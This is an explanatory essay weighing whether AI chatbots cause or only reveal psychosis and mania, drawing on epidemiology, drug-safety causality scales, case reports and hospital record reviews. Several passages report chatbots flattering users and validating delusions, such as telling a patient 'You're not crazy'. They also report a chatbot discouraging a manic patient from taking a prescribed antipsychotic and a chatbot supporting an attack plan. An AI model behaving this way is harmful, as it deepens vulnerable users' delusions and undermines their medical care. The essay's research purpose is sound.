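# Do chatbots cause psychiatric crises or only reveal them? Methods, evidence and law

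## What separates causing a crisis from revealing one

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT are programs that hold open-ended conversations in writing or speech. More than a billion people use them for homework, office work, company and advice. Some have become delusional, manic or suicidal during weeks of heavy use, and their doctors, families and lawyers want to know what part the chatbot played. The phenomenon is popularly called "AI psychosis". In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) prefer "AI-associated psychosis", which covers psychosis that begins or worsens alongside chatbot use and leaves open which caused which.

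The claim that a chatbot caused a crisis depends on what would have happened without the chatbot. A student might talk to a chatbot every night for two months and then arrive at a hospital convinced that he has found an equation that will end war. Would he have had the same crisis, at the same time and as severe, without the chatbot? Epidemiologists call this a counterfactual question. His doctors know what happened, but not how those two months would have gone without the chatbot. The most anyone can do is estimate that from other people or from other periods of his life.

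### Five answers

He might have stayed well without the chatbot, in which case it caused a new illness.

A patient who falls ill after using a chatbot might have fallen ill anyway, but a year or five years later. On the day of admission, an illness that the chatbot brought forward looks the same as one that would never have occurred without it. To tell them apart, we would need to know whether the patient would have fallen ill later without the chatbot, which we can't observe. The loss of healthy years is a harm in both cases.

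A chatbot may also worsen an illness that was already under way, turning what might have been a few bad weeks at home into a month on a locked ward. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) lists allegations that would fit this description, namely that chatbots advised users to stop their medication or to see less of family and friends.

A fourth possibility is that the student would have been just as ill, on the same date, with a delusion about something else. The chatbot would then be the subject of the delusion and have no part in its origin. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* recounts how people with psychosis have included current technology in their delusions for over a century, and *AI psychosis is not a new threat* compares chatbots to the radio and television sets that patients once believed were sending them messages. Augustin and colleagues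 think the comparison may miss something, because a radio does not reply. They propose, as a working hypothesis, that some people now develop delusions in conversation with the technology, whereas earlier delusions were only about it. They leave open whether this is a new mechanism or an old one working faster.

Last comes coincidence. The student used a chatbot, as most students do, and he fell ill.

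Clinicians also sort cases by whether the chatbot was the catalyst, amplifier, coauthor or object of the delusion. These categories overlap with the five answers but don't match them one for one.

A chatbot that makes a psychiatric episode worse or brings it on earlier has caused part of the harm, even if the person would have had an episode anyway. Much of the public argument overlooks this and counts only a new illness as causation. UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* (2026), an interview with the psychiatrist Karthik Sarma, answers its title's question with "Probably not" in the subtitle. Sarma describes two alternatives to direct causation. The first is that heavy chatbot use is a symptom. He compares it to the many showers a patient of his with bipolar disorder takes during manic episodes, which are an early sign of the mania and not its cause. The second is that the person would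 have had an episode regardless, but the chatbot made it worse or made it happen earlier. Only the first is really an alternative to causation. The "Probably not" fits the narrower claim that a chatbot could trigger psychosis or mania in someone with no underlying vulnerability. Sarma thinks this is unlikely but adds that nobody knows for sure.

A chatbot can also both cause and reveal the same crisis. Psychiatrists commonly explain psychosis with a diathesis-stress model, in which an illness appears when a vulnerability (such as inherited risk or an earlier episode) combines with a stress or trigger. Where an illness needs both, removing either one prevents it. If a hundred people fall ill this way, vulnerability and the trigger each account for all hundred crises, so the shares do not have to add up to 100 percent. A brother who says "he was always fragile" and a wife who says "it was the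 chatbot" may both be right. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) takes roughly this position, describing chatbots as "contextual modifiers" that shape the onset or structure of psychotic experiences within established models of vulnerability.

### Psychosis, mania and the first episode

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality through delusions, hallucinations or disorganised thought. The American diagnostic manual, DSM-5-TR, defines a delusion as a fixed belief that does not change in light of conflicting evidence, and a hallucination as a perception-like experience with no external stimulus. Au Yeung and colleagues find delusions in most reported chatbot cases, more often grandiose than persecutory, while hallucinations are rare and classic disorganised speech is not prominent. This pattern might reflect something distinctive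 about the chatbot's role, but it might equally reflect which cases people write up, since a strange belief documented in a transcript makes a better story than incoherent speech.

Mania is a sustained period of abnormally high or irritable mood and energy, with little need for sleep, racing thoughts and often reckless plans. It is the defining feature of bipolar I disorder. Severe mania can include delusions, in which case it also counts as psychosis. Mania makes cause and symptom hard to tell apart, because a manic person talks and writes more, at all hours. If a chatbot log grows from twenty messages a night to four hundred, the heavier use could be contributing to the mania or resulting from it.

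A first episode is the first time a person's psychotic symptoms come to clinical attention. Epidemiologists like to count first episodes because each person can have only one, and because a relapse in someone with a long history has too many possible explanations. The definition's weakness is that it depends on clinical attention, and symptoms often start weeks or months before a doctor sees them. The date in the hospital record can therefore fall well after the illness began, and heavy chatbot use that seems to come before the illness may have started after it.

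### Why anyone suspected chatbots

In August 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked in the title of a *Schizophrenia Bulletin* editorial whether generative AI chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. According to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, the hypothesis began as a gut feeling after Østergaard had experimented with ChatGPT. As PsyPost summarises the argument, talking to something that seems alive while knowing it is a machine creates cognitive dissonance that could trigger psychosis in predisposed people, especially if the machine confirms far-fetched ideas. The obscurity of the technology also left room for paranoia. There were no verified cases at the time, so Østergaard gave hypothetical examples of a user who believes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying through the chatbot and another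 who has devised a plan to save the planet with its help.

Østergaard made his prediction in 2023, so he could not have fitted it to the cases of 2025, and this gives it some weight as evidence. The prediction helps less in distinguishing between the five answers, because a delusion that merely took the chatbot as its subject would also have fulfilled it. Østergaard has since said that he is "quite certain" of a causal relationship, but in the same sentence he called his personal opinion "quite uninteresting" until someone tests it.

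Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, is one of three features that attract most of the suspicion. Experimenters have measured it in many models. It comes largely from training, in which developers ask people to rate a model's answers and then adjust the model towards the answers that rate well. People tend to rate agreement well. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) call this a proxy failure, because training maximises approval as a stand-in for the user's long-term good. They describe a resulting loop in which a user voices a suspicion, the chatbot validates it, the exchange stays in the conversation and influences the next reply, and the user comes back more convinced. A person who is forming a delusion needs someone to tell them that the idea makes no sense, which the chatbot in this loop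 doesn't do.

Memory across chats lets a chatbot pick up a user's theory where last week's conversation left it. This removes a natural break, because without memory the user has to explain the theory from scratch in each conversation, and it may not hold up. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, count memory and personalisation among the ways developers optimise chatbots for user satisfaction. Augustin and colleagues describe the result as "hyperpersonalized generation", output built around the user's own ideas, history and characteristics.

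The third feature is very long conversations. A human listener gets bored, disagrees, or goes to bed, but Augustin and colleagues point out that a chatbot can keep elaborating a worrying line of thought for as long as the user keeps typing. Dohnány and colleagues add that safety tests before release often use short simulated conversations, while some real ones run for days, and that the longer a conversation gets, the more chance its own content has to steer the model into behaviour the tests never reached. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* suggests that constant availability also leads users to sleep less and spend less time with other people, and lost sleep and social withdrawal are risk factors for psychosis whatever the chatbot writes.

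### Measuring what the chatbot added

Excess risk is the risk among people exposed to something, minus the risk the same people would have had without it. If 50 in 100,000 heavy chatbot users have a first episode in a year, and 30 of those same 100,000 would have had one anyway, the excess risk is 20 per 100,000. Relative risk is the risk among the exposed divided by the risk among comparable unexposed people, here 50/30, or about 1.7. With $R_1$ for the risk with the chatbot and $R_0$ for the risk without it,

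$$R_1 - R_0 = R_0 \times (RR - 1).$$

Nobody can observe $R_0$ for people who did use chatbots, so researchers estimate it from other people. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how comparable the two groups are.

The five answers also affect a count of first episodes differently. New illnesses raise it. An illness brought forward raises it in one year and lowers it in a later one, leaving no excess over a lifetime. An illness made worse doesn't change the count, though this may be the most common harm. The other two don't change it either, because the chatbot did not raise the risk. A study could therefore find a relative risk of exactly 1 for first episodes even if chatbots were lengthening hospital stays across the country.

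Confounding is a false or distorted association that arises because a third factor affects both exposure and outcome. For example, bereavement may lead a widower to use a chatbot and also contribute to a breakdown. Among people like him, chatbot use and breakdowns would be associated even if neither affected the other. Olisaeloka and colleagues list loneliness, isolation and stress among the drivers of sustained use. Sleep is harder to handle because insomnia can be a cause or a result of chatbot use. If insomnia comes first and leads to both the chatbot use and the illness, it is a confounder, and researchers should adjust for it. If the chatbot keeps the user up and the lost sleep contributes to the illness, adjusting for sleep will remove some of the effect researchers are looking for.

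Reverse causation means that early illness increases the exposure. Sarma's showers are an example, as is the person who has stopped sleeping and starts chatting all night. Drug safety researchers call this protopathic bias, and it can make a painkiller seem to cause a disease when it was taken for the disease's first pains. There is good reason to expect the same bias with chatbots, because the scoping review reports that people in a first episode often put questions about their delusional perceptions to search engines in the early stages, and chatbots are replacing search engines. We would therefore expect chatbot use to surge in the weeks before an admission even if chatbots were harmless. But Olisaeloka and colleagues consider it plausible that unrecognised symptoms drive the use and the use then aggravates the symptoms, so the same case could involve reverse causation at first and real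 harm later.

Effect modification means that a real effect is larger in some people than in others. An all-night conversation might leave most users tired but trigger mania in a user with bipolar disorder.

### Vulnerability on both sides of the argument

Vulnerability to psychosis can be a confounder or an effect modifier, and the two lead to opposite conclusions about whether the chatbot causes crises. In a hypothetical example, the yearly risk of a first psychotic episode is 1,000 in 100,000 for vulnerable people and 10 in 100,000 for everyone else. If 2% of people who are not heavy chatbot users are vulnerable, that group has 29.8 first episodes per 100,000 people a year.

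In one hypothetical scenario, chatbots are harmless, but vulnerable people are drawn to them and make up 4% of heavy users. In another, vulnerable people are no more drawn to chatbots than anyone else, but heavy use doubles their risk of a crisis.

| | Chatbot attracts vulnerable people | Chatbot harms vulnerable people |
|---|---|---|
| Share of heavy users who are vulnerable | 4% | 2% |
| Yearly risk of a vulnerable heavy user, per 100,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
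| First episodes per 100,000 heavy users | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| Relative risk, unadjusted | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Share of those patients who were vulnerable | 81% | 80% |
| Episodes per 100,000 that would vanish without chatbots | 0 | 20 |

A hospital would see practically the same thing in both worlds. Heavy users would fall ill at 1.7 times the usual rate, and four in five of the patients would have a vulnerability. The finding that most patients had a psychiatric history, often cited in the chatbot's defence, is therefore equally consistent with a harmless chatbot and a harmful one. To tell the two apart, researchers have to compare vulnerable heavy users with vulnerable people who are not heavy users. In the first world, where the chatbot is harmless, both groups have a risk of 1,000 in 100,000, and in the second the heavy users have twice that risk.

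In real populations, chatbots may well cause some crises while also attracting people who are already vulnerable. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites emerging evidence that people at elevated risk of psychosis are more prone to problematic use of digital media. This supports the idea that vulnerable people are drawn to chatbots, but it is not evidence against chatbots causing crises.

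### How many crises coincidence would produce

The best available figure for how often psychosis begins comes from *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019), which combined 44 estimates from 27 publications. It found 26.6 first episodes per 100,000 person-years (95% confidence interval 22.0 to 31.7), where a person-year is one person followed for one year. All of the studies appeared before ChatGPT existed, so the rate can serve as a baseline unaffected by chatbots.

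ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, up from more than 900 million in February, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. Multiplying the two gives

$$1{,}200{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{26.6}{100{,}000} \approx 319{,}000.$$

About 319,000 users a year, or about 870 a day, would have a first episode of psychosis even if chatbots had no effect. (February's user count gives about 240,000 a year.) Many of them will have talked to ChatGPT in the preceding week, some about the ideas that brought them to hospital. Journalists could therefore report true and harrowing cases every day without showing that ChatGPT had harmed anyone.

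The same arithmetic does not rule out harm from the companies' chatbots. Suppose that chatbot use carries a relative risk of 1.1, an effect too small for most epidemiological studies to detect reliably. That would add about 32,000 first episodes a year (24,000 on February's count). Of the 351,000 people who would then fall ill, one in eleven would have done so because of the chatbot. A count of cases could not identify these people, or even show that there were any, because the uncertainty in the baseline is larger than their number.

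The size of the difference depends on the assumptions, several of which are rough. Jongsma and colleagues emphasize the variation between places more than the average.

| Rate applied to all 1.2 billion users | First episodes per 100,000 person-years | Expected by coincidence, per year | Added by a relative risk of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled estimate | 26.6 | 319,000 | 32,000 |
| Lower end of the confidence interval | 22.0 | 264,000 | 26,000 |
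| Upper end of the confidence interval | 31.7 | 380,000 | 38,000 |
| Lowest site (Santiago, Spain) | 6.3 | 76,000 | 7,600 |
| Highest site (United States) | 90.0 | 1,080,000 | 108,000 |
| Ages 18–24, six-country study | 44.2 | 530,000 | 53,000 |
| Ages 60–64, six-country study | 5.5 | 66,000 | 6,600 |

The pooled rate covers ages 18 to 64, and ChatGPT's users have a different age mix from the people in those studies. Psychosis tends to begin in adolescence and early adulthood, when people also use generative AI most, according to the review of adolescent mental health. This overlap raises the number of cases expected by coincidence and means that many young patients will be chatbot users. Applying the rate to the whole world is even less reliable, because 79% of the 177 publications that Jongsma and colleagues reviewed came from Europe and only two came from Africa. Differences in method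 also explain part of the variation in rates. Studies based on population registers reported much higher rates of non-affective psychosis and schizophrenia than studies that counted people arriving at a service.

The calculation also treats weekly users as a fixed population followed for a year. But people come and go, so more of them use ChatGPT at some point in a year than in any single week. The user count may also be too high, because a person with two accounts may be counted twice. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) discusses this objection to the 1.2 billion figure.

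A fairer objection to the calculation is that it includes all weekly users, while the concern is mainly about heavy users. If, for illustration, one weekly user in a hundred is heavy, that makes 12 million people, of whom about 3,200 would have a first episode each year by coincidence. An excess would be much easier to detect against 3,200 than against the 319,000 expected among all weekly users. But Au Yeung and colleagues note that data are lacking on the many people who use chatbots intensively without apparent harm. Without those data, the figure of one in a hundred is a guess.

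## Case reports and hospital record reviews

Doctors learned of AI-associated psychosis through individual cases, which have no comparison group. Drug safety specialists have long had the same problem. When a man's liver fails three weeks after he starts a new drug, they have to judge from his history alone whether the drug caused it. Their rules for making that judgment work reasonably well for chatbots too.

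### How drug safety judges a single case

An assessor starts with timing, because harm that began before the exposure can't have come from it. The assessor then looks for other causes, such as an illness or a second drug. Two further tests compare the patient's condition on and off the drug. In a dechallenge, the patient stops the drug and the doctor watches whether the harm fades. The patient then resumes it in a rechallenge, to see whether the harm returns. Manjhi, Singh and Kumar (2024), in *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions*, treat these four as the fundamental criteria. Some scales also ask whether a higher dose made the harm worse.

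An illness that follows one exposure may be a coincidence, but chance is a less likely explanation if the illness returns soon after a second exposure. This reasoning works better for a rash, which fades within days of the last tablet and is unlikely to come back on its own, than for psychosis, which can lift and return with no outside cause.

Rechallenge can mislead even with an ordinary drug. *Oral semaglutide-associated depression in a patient with type 2 diabetes mellitus* describes a patient whose depression returned when the dose of a diabetes drug went back up after a two-week break. The drug has a half-life of about a week, so about a quarter of it was still in the body when rechallenge began. The case report therefore treats the recurrence as support for a causal link, not confirmation of one.

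The World Health Organization developed the WHO-UMC scale with the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden. An assessor using the scale weighs the whole history and chooses one of six categories.

| WHO-UMC category | What the case looks like |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing; no disease or other drug explains it; plausible response to stopping; a specific, recognised kind of event; satisfactory rechallenge if one is necessary |
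| Probable | Reasonable timing; other causes unlikely; reasonable response to stopping; no rechallenge needed |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but disease or other drugs could also explain it; information on stopping may be missing |
| Unlikely | Timing makes a link improbable; other explanations are plausible |
| Conditional | The assessor needs more data or is still examining them |
| Unassessable | The information is too thin or contradictory, and nobody can add to it |

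A chatbot case can hardly be rated "certain". That category requires an event whose features identify its cause, and no known feature distinguishes a psychosis brought on by a chatbot from any other psychosis.

The Naranjo score replaces the overall judgement with ten questions and fixed points. Three questions are worth up to two points each: whether the harm followed the exposure, whether it returned on re-exposure, and whether the assessor can rule out other causes. The rest are worth at most one point each. Totals range from −4 to 13. A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

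Scales like these exist because experts can disagree widely when they judge without a structure, as *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment* notes. But Manjhi and colleagues point out that no scale is accepted as the gold standard, and that the Naranjo score is applied to one drug at a time and doesn't account for interactions between drugs. The Naranjo score's limitation matters a great deal in the best-known chatbot case.

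### The woman who looked for her brother

Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) published one of the first detailed clinical accounts, *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta, Sarma and colleagues, 2025). It describes "Ms. A", a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis or mania. She took the antidepressant venlafaxine and the stimulant methylphenidate for depression, generalised anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder.

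After 36 hours without sleep while on call, she started using GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. She asked it some mundane questions and others about her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier. She wondered whether he had made an AI copy of himself that she was "supposed to find". She stayed up another night, gave the chatbot details about him, pressed it to "unlock" more, and encouraged it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. It also produced a long list of his traces online and described "digital resurrection tools" as an emerging technology. As her conviction grew, it wrote, "You’re not crazy. You’re not stuck. You’re at the edge of something."

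Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and disorganised, believing that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Staff withheld her methylphenidate, tapered her venlafaxine and tried three antipsychotics in turn. Her delusions cleared on the third, cariprazine, with a sedative at night as needed. She went home after seven days.

Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the cariprazine and restarted both earlier drugs. She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler, and had long conversations with it about a budding relationship. By then GPT-5 had replaced the earlier model, and she found it "much harder to manipulate". Three months after the first episode, she lost sleep again because of air travel. The delusion about her brother came back, along with a belief that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She recovered on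 cariprazine within three days.

The illness faded in hospital and returned after she resumed using the chatbot, which looks like the strongest pattern a single case can offer. Pierre and colleagues published no Naranjo score, but their account contains enough detail to calculate one. The table gives separate scores for the chatbot and the stimulant, based on a literal reading of each question.

| Naranjo question | Points for yes / no | Chatbot | Methylphenidate |
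|---|---|---|---|
| Do earlier conclusive reports exist? | 1 / 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Did the harm follow the exposure? | 2 / −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Did it improve after stopping or an antidote? | 1 / 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Did it return on resuming? | 2 / −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Could other causes explain it? | −1 / 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Did it return on a placebo? | −1 / 1 | 0 (not tried) | 0 (not tried) |
| Did blood tests find a toxic level? | 1 / 0 | 0 | 0 |
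| Did it vary with the dose? | 1 / 0 | 0 (unknown) | 0 (unknown) |
| Had a similar product done this before? | 1 / 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Does objective evidence confirm the harm? | 1 / 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **5, probable** | **6, probable** |

The stimulant scores one point higher than the chatbot because doctors already know that stimulants can cause psychosis. Otherwise the scores match, since she stopped and restarted both at about the same time. The rechallenge cannot isolate the chatbot's effect because her psychiatrist had also restarted two drugs and withdrawn the antipsychotic. An assessor who answered "do not know" to the questions on stopping and resuming would give the chatbot 2 points, or "possible". The WHO-UMC scale also gives "possible", because other drugs or a mood disorder could explain the episode.

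Lost sleep may be a likelier cause than the chatbot or the stimulant. It came just before both episodes. Between them, she was using the chatbot and taking the stimulant again, yet Pierre and colleagues mention no delusions until she travelled. But she was also using the chatbot on the second sleepless night of the first episode, so it may have had some of its effect by keeping her awake.

Drug cases have no equivalent of the chat log, which let Pierre and colleagues read what ChatGPT wrote to the patient and when. They conclude that it "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in forming her delusions. They are more doubtful about the second episode, which arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, and they say this supports the possibility that the chatbot's part was more coincidental than causal. The delusion also seems to have started with her, in an early question about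 an AI brother whom she was "supposed to find". The log is good evidence that the chatbot helped shape what she believed, but much weaker evidence that she would have stayed well without it.

### Drugs, a fever and a clean history

In other cases, the order of events suggests that the chatbot was not the original cause. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who took about ten grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms, a liquid preparation of psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. Over the next six nights, he slept about five hours in total and had long conversations with ChatGPT, which he said was to make sense of the psychedelic experience. He came to believe that his brain had been perfected.

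Routine blood tests were normal. Doctors did not do a brain scan or an electroencephalogram (a recording of the brain's electrical activity), because he had taken the drugs so recently and showed no neurological signs. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative.

Yet the chatbot may have made this man's illness worse even if the drugs started it. When doctors in the emergency department prescribed olanzapine, an antipsychotic, he declined it and cited advice from a chatbot. In the transcript, ChatGPT did discourage him from taking it and played down the possibility of mania. Doctors then detained him under the Mental Health Act. It is hard to say how much the refusal harmed him, since he accepted olanzapine once he was on the ward and later stopped taking it, against medical advice, while still recovering.

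The ward's care plan included "no ChatGPT", and he improved over two weeks. As a dechallenge, this has the same flaw as Ms. A's recovery, because he also got medication, sleep and time away from drugs during those weeks.

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl in West London whose parents brought her to hospital after a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia, confusion that came and went, and bizarre behaviour. She had a fast pulse and a slight fever, believed she had special powers, and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Fever with fluctuating confusion can mean an infection or inflammation of the brain, so paediatricians investigated extensively. They found no physical disease, although Aquilina thinks the girl probably had a viral illness. She had also been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks.

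Her parents had found thousands of messages on her phone, going back three months, in which a chatbot assured her that a boy returned her feelings and suggested that she had supernatural powers. Because the chats began so early, reverse causation is less likely than if they had started that week. But she had a family history of mood disorder and earlier depressive symptoms. Her mania cleared over three weeks of treatment, a depressive episode followed about two months after she first came to hospital, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. Given that later course, it is plausible that she would have become manic at some point anyway, and that the chatbot, the virus, the caffeine or the lost sleep brought the episode forward.

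Normal medical tests are easy to overrate in cases like these. They rule out an inflamed brain or a failing thyroid, which makes every remaining explanation more likely. Those explanations include ordinary bipolar disorder, which has no blood test.

A Danish case comes closest to having no plausible cause other than chatbot use. A man in his twenties had no personal or family history of mental illness, took no drugs, and generally slept about eight hours a night, according to his smartwatch. Blood tests, a heart tracing and a neurological examination were all normal. Three months before his admission in 2025, he had uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. Over the following weeks, ChatGPT encouraged him as he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock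 market.

Østergaard and the man's psychiatrist share his view that the episode would never have happened without ChatGPT. Their confidence rests mostly on the absence of other causes, but he did have some: an unfinished thesis, a dying relative and two seriously ill parents. People in his position also have first manic episodes without a chatbot. Giving ChatGPT 200 pages of diary might even have been an early sign of the episode. His recovery is also weak evidence about the cause. His symptoms seemed to ease on the ward while he kept writing to ChatGPT, and he never took the prescribed olanzapine. But he later said that he had still been psychotic at discharge and had known what to say to get out.

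The man had told the emergency department that some of his ideas came from ChatGPT, but nobody asked him more about it. His doctors did not learn how large a part the chatbot had played until about six months after his discharge, when he read a newspaper article about such cases and contacted the journalist.

### Catalyst, amplifier, coauthor or object

The computer scientist Matthew Flathers, the patient adviser Spencer Roux and the psychiatrist John Torous proposed sorting such cases by the role the chatbot played. Torous explains the scheme in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026).

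A chatbot is a catalyst if it triggers psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of psychotic illness, and an amplifier if it worsens the symptoms of someone with a documented history. Torous's example of an amplifier is a patient who is managing an established illness well until a fake romance with a chatbot keeps them up all night and away from other people. The chatbot is a coauthor when it develops a story with the user that leads towards risky action. Torous cites the intruder who entered Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen, after a chatbot had supported his plan. The chatbot is an object when the delusion is about it, as when someone developing schizophrenia comes to believe that the chatbot has supernatural powers. Taking the chatbot away from that person would probably not stop the schizophrenia.

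The scheme is useful for describing cases, but doctors can't assign two of its roles without already knowing whether the chatbot caused the illness. Torous describes the catalyst role as one where the person "was not likely to develop the illness", and the object role as one where the illness would probably continue regardless. Both depend on what would have happened without the chatbot, which a doctor reading a patient's notes cannot observe. Ms. A could be a catalyst case, because she had never been psychotic before, but at least her second episode, when she thought that ChatGPT was taking over her phone, could also fit the object role.

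Torous is comfortable calling catalyst cases very rare. He treats psychosis, expected a wave of patients when the news stories began, and never saw one. That is good evidence against a very large effect, but a clinic would not notice a modest one. If a clinic normally sees 50 first episodes a year, a relative risk of 1.1 for its whole population would raise that to 55, and chance alone commonly moves such a count by seven in either direction.

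### Searching the records in Aarhus

Case reports describe patients whom someone found interesting enough to write up. A search of hospital records covers everyone a service has treated, so it can at least measure how often doctors mention chatbots in connection with a psychiatric crisis.

Østergaard's group in Aarhus searched the notes of all 53,974 patients who had contact with the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. These services cover about 1.4 million people, and their staff wrote 10.7 million notes in that period. The group searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings that they had asked ChatGPT to list, and found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers read these notes independently, settled disagreements by discussion, and judged that 38 patients' notes were compatible with harm from chatbot use.

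Delusions were the main problem in 11 of the 38 patients, suicidality or self-harm in six, and eating disorders in five. Mania and every other category each had fewer than five patients. Privacy rules kept the researchers from describing individuals. The notes also showed 32 patients using chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for instance to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely, and 20 using them for practical tasks.

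The standard for inclusion was low. A note qualified if chatbot use "potentially contributes" to symptoms, and the instructions counted cases where the chatbot was only the subject of a delusion. For some of the 11 patients with delusions, the chatbot may therefore have influenced only what the delusion was about. The researchers say the notes are not evidence of a causal effect, because nobody knows how these patients would have fared without a chatbot.

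In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the 38 patients "the tip of the iceberg". The notes probably miss most chatbot use, since they mention it for only 126 of 53,974 patients, or about one in 430. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of respondents said they used chatbots for their mental health. These rates may not apply to the Aarhus patients, because the respondents were members of the German and British public and American chatbot users, and because the Aarhus search period began before ChatGPT existed. But if even a quarter of the Aarhus patients had used chatbots this way, that would be about 13,500 people, and the notes would mention chatbot use for fewer than 1% of them.

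Unrecorded chatbot use is harder to estimate. Doctors don't routinely ask about chatbots, so their notes tend to mention them when a patient brings up the subject or when something has gone wrong. Harmless use is therefore less likely to be recorded than harmful use, and the 38 in 126 can't be taken as the share of users who come to harm. If doctors asked more often, they would find more patients like the 38, but also many whose use had nothing to do with their illness. Østergaard attributes part of the rise in mentions over time to staff becoming more aware of the technology.

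### Vanderbilt's 28 patients

The largest review so far is *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee. The researchers searched 578,058 records of 215,712 patients, written between December 2022 and April 2026, for AI-related keywords. They kept only patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder and discarded accidental matches by hand. Two raters then sorted the remaining 73 patients into three groups.

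The raters judged from the notes that chatbot use had worsened psychosis in 28 patients. Another 17 had used a chatbot for something neutral, such as finding recipes. The remaining 28 had delusions involving AI but no documented chatbot use.

| | Chatbot use worsened psychosis | Neutral use | AI in the delusion, no documented use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 28 | 17 | 28 |
| Median age | 27.5 | 29 | 36.5 |
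| Male | 68% | 88% | 50% |
| Earlier psychiatric hospital stay | 57% | 82% | 79% |
| Earlier outpatient treatment | 86% | 94% | 79% |
| First psychotic episode | 17 (61%) | 3 (18%) | 8 (29%) |
| Schizophrenia | 25% | 47% | 18% |
| Bipolar disorder with psychotic features | 25% | 18% | 11% |

ChatGPT appeared by name in the notes for 15 of the 28 cases where chatbot use had worsened the psychosis, and 24 of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. The raters then used the scheme of Flathers, Roux and Torous to class 18 patients as amplifier cases, six as object cases and three as catalyst cases. No patient fitted the coauthor role, and one fitted none of the four roles.

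The most striking result is that first episodes made up a significantly larger share of cases than in either comparison group. We would expect this if chatbots trigger psychosis in people who were well, but also under reverse causation, where early psychosis leads people to use chatbots. Psychosis often begins with a prodrome, weeks to years in which a person feels that something is wrong or strangely significant but is not yet clearly psychotic. During this time, they may turn to a chatbot about what they are feeling. A patient ten years into schizophrenia already has a diagnosis, a doctor and usually medication, so they may have less need to ask a chatbot.

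The raters' own classification suggests that symptoms often came first. They classed all but ten of the 28 patients as amplifier cases, so at least seven of the 17 first-episode patients must have been amplifier cases. A first-episode patient can count as one because Bergson and colleagues define an amplifier as a chatbot that worsens pre-existing symptoms, whereas Torous's version requires a documented history of psychosis. For those seven or more patients, the raters judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms, not started the illness. It may have turned a vague suspicion into a conviction or brought the first admission forward.

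Ordinary record-keeping could also produce some of the difference. A patient who arrives with a first psychosis gets a long interview about the preceding weeks, in which heavy chatbot use is likely to come up. A patient who has attended for years has a long record, with many more chances for someone to have noted a harmless use, such as finding a recipe on ChatGPT. Long-standing patients would then be overrepresented in the neutral group even if chatbots had the same effect at every stage of illness.

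Bergson and colleagues infer that early psychosis "may confer particular vulnerability" to harmful chatbot use. The finding that 61% of affected patients were in a first episode cannot establish this, because it does not show what share of first-episode patients were affected. To calculate that share, one would need to know how many first-episode patients Vanderbilt treated and how many of them used chatbots.

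Of the 28 patients, 17 were in their first psychotic episode and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital before, so at least five were in both groups. Those patients had presumably been in hospital for something else, such as depression. A psychiatric service is a poor place to look for crises in people with no psychiatric past, and only three of the 28 had no history of psychiatric medication. This matters for the low number of catalyst cases, because the paper reserves that role for "previously healthy individuals". If the raters took the phrase strictly, no more than three patients could have qualified, whatever the chatbot had done.

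The role assignments are somewhat uncertain. The two raters agreed on 83.3% of them and a third rater settled the rest, but amplifier was so common that raters who assigned roles at random in the final proportions would have agreed about 47% of the time.

### What 0.013% means

Vanderbilt's main figure is 28 patients, or 0.013%, but the paper describes the denominator in two ways. In the results it is everyone receiving mental health care, while in the discussion the figure is "conditional on a patient receiving a psychosis diagnosis". The first description is correct, because 0.013% is 28 divided by 215,712, the number of patients in the whole group. The share among patients with psychosis must be much higher. If, say, one in twenty patients had such a diagnosis, it would be about 0.26%.

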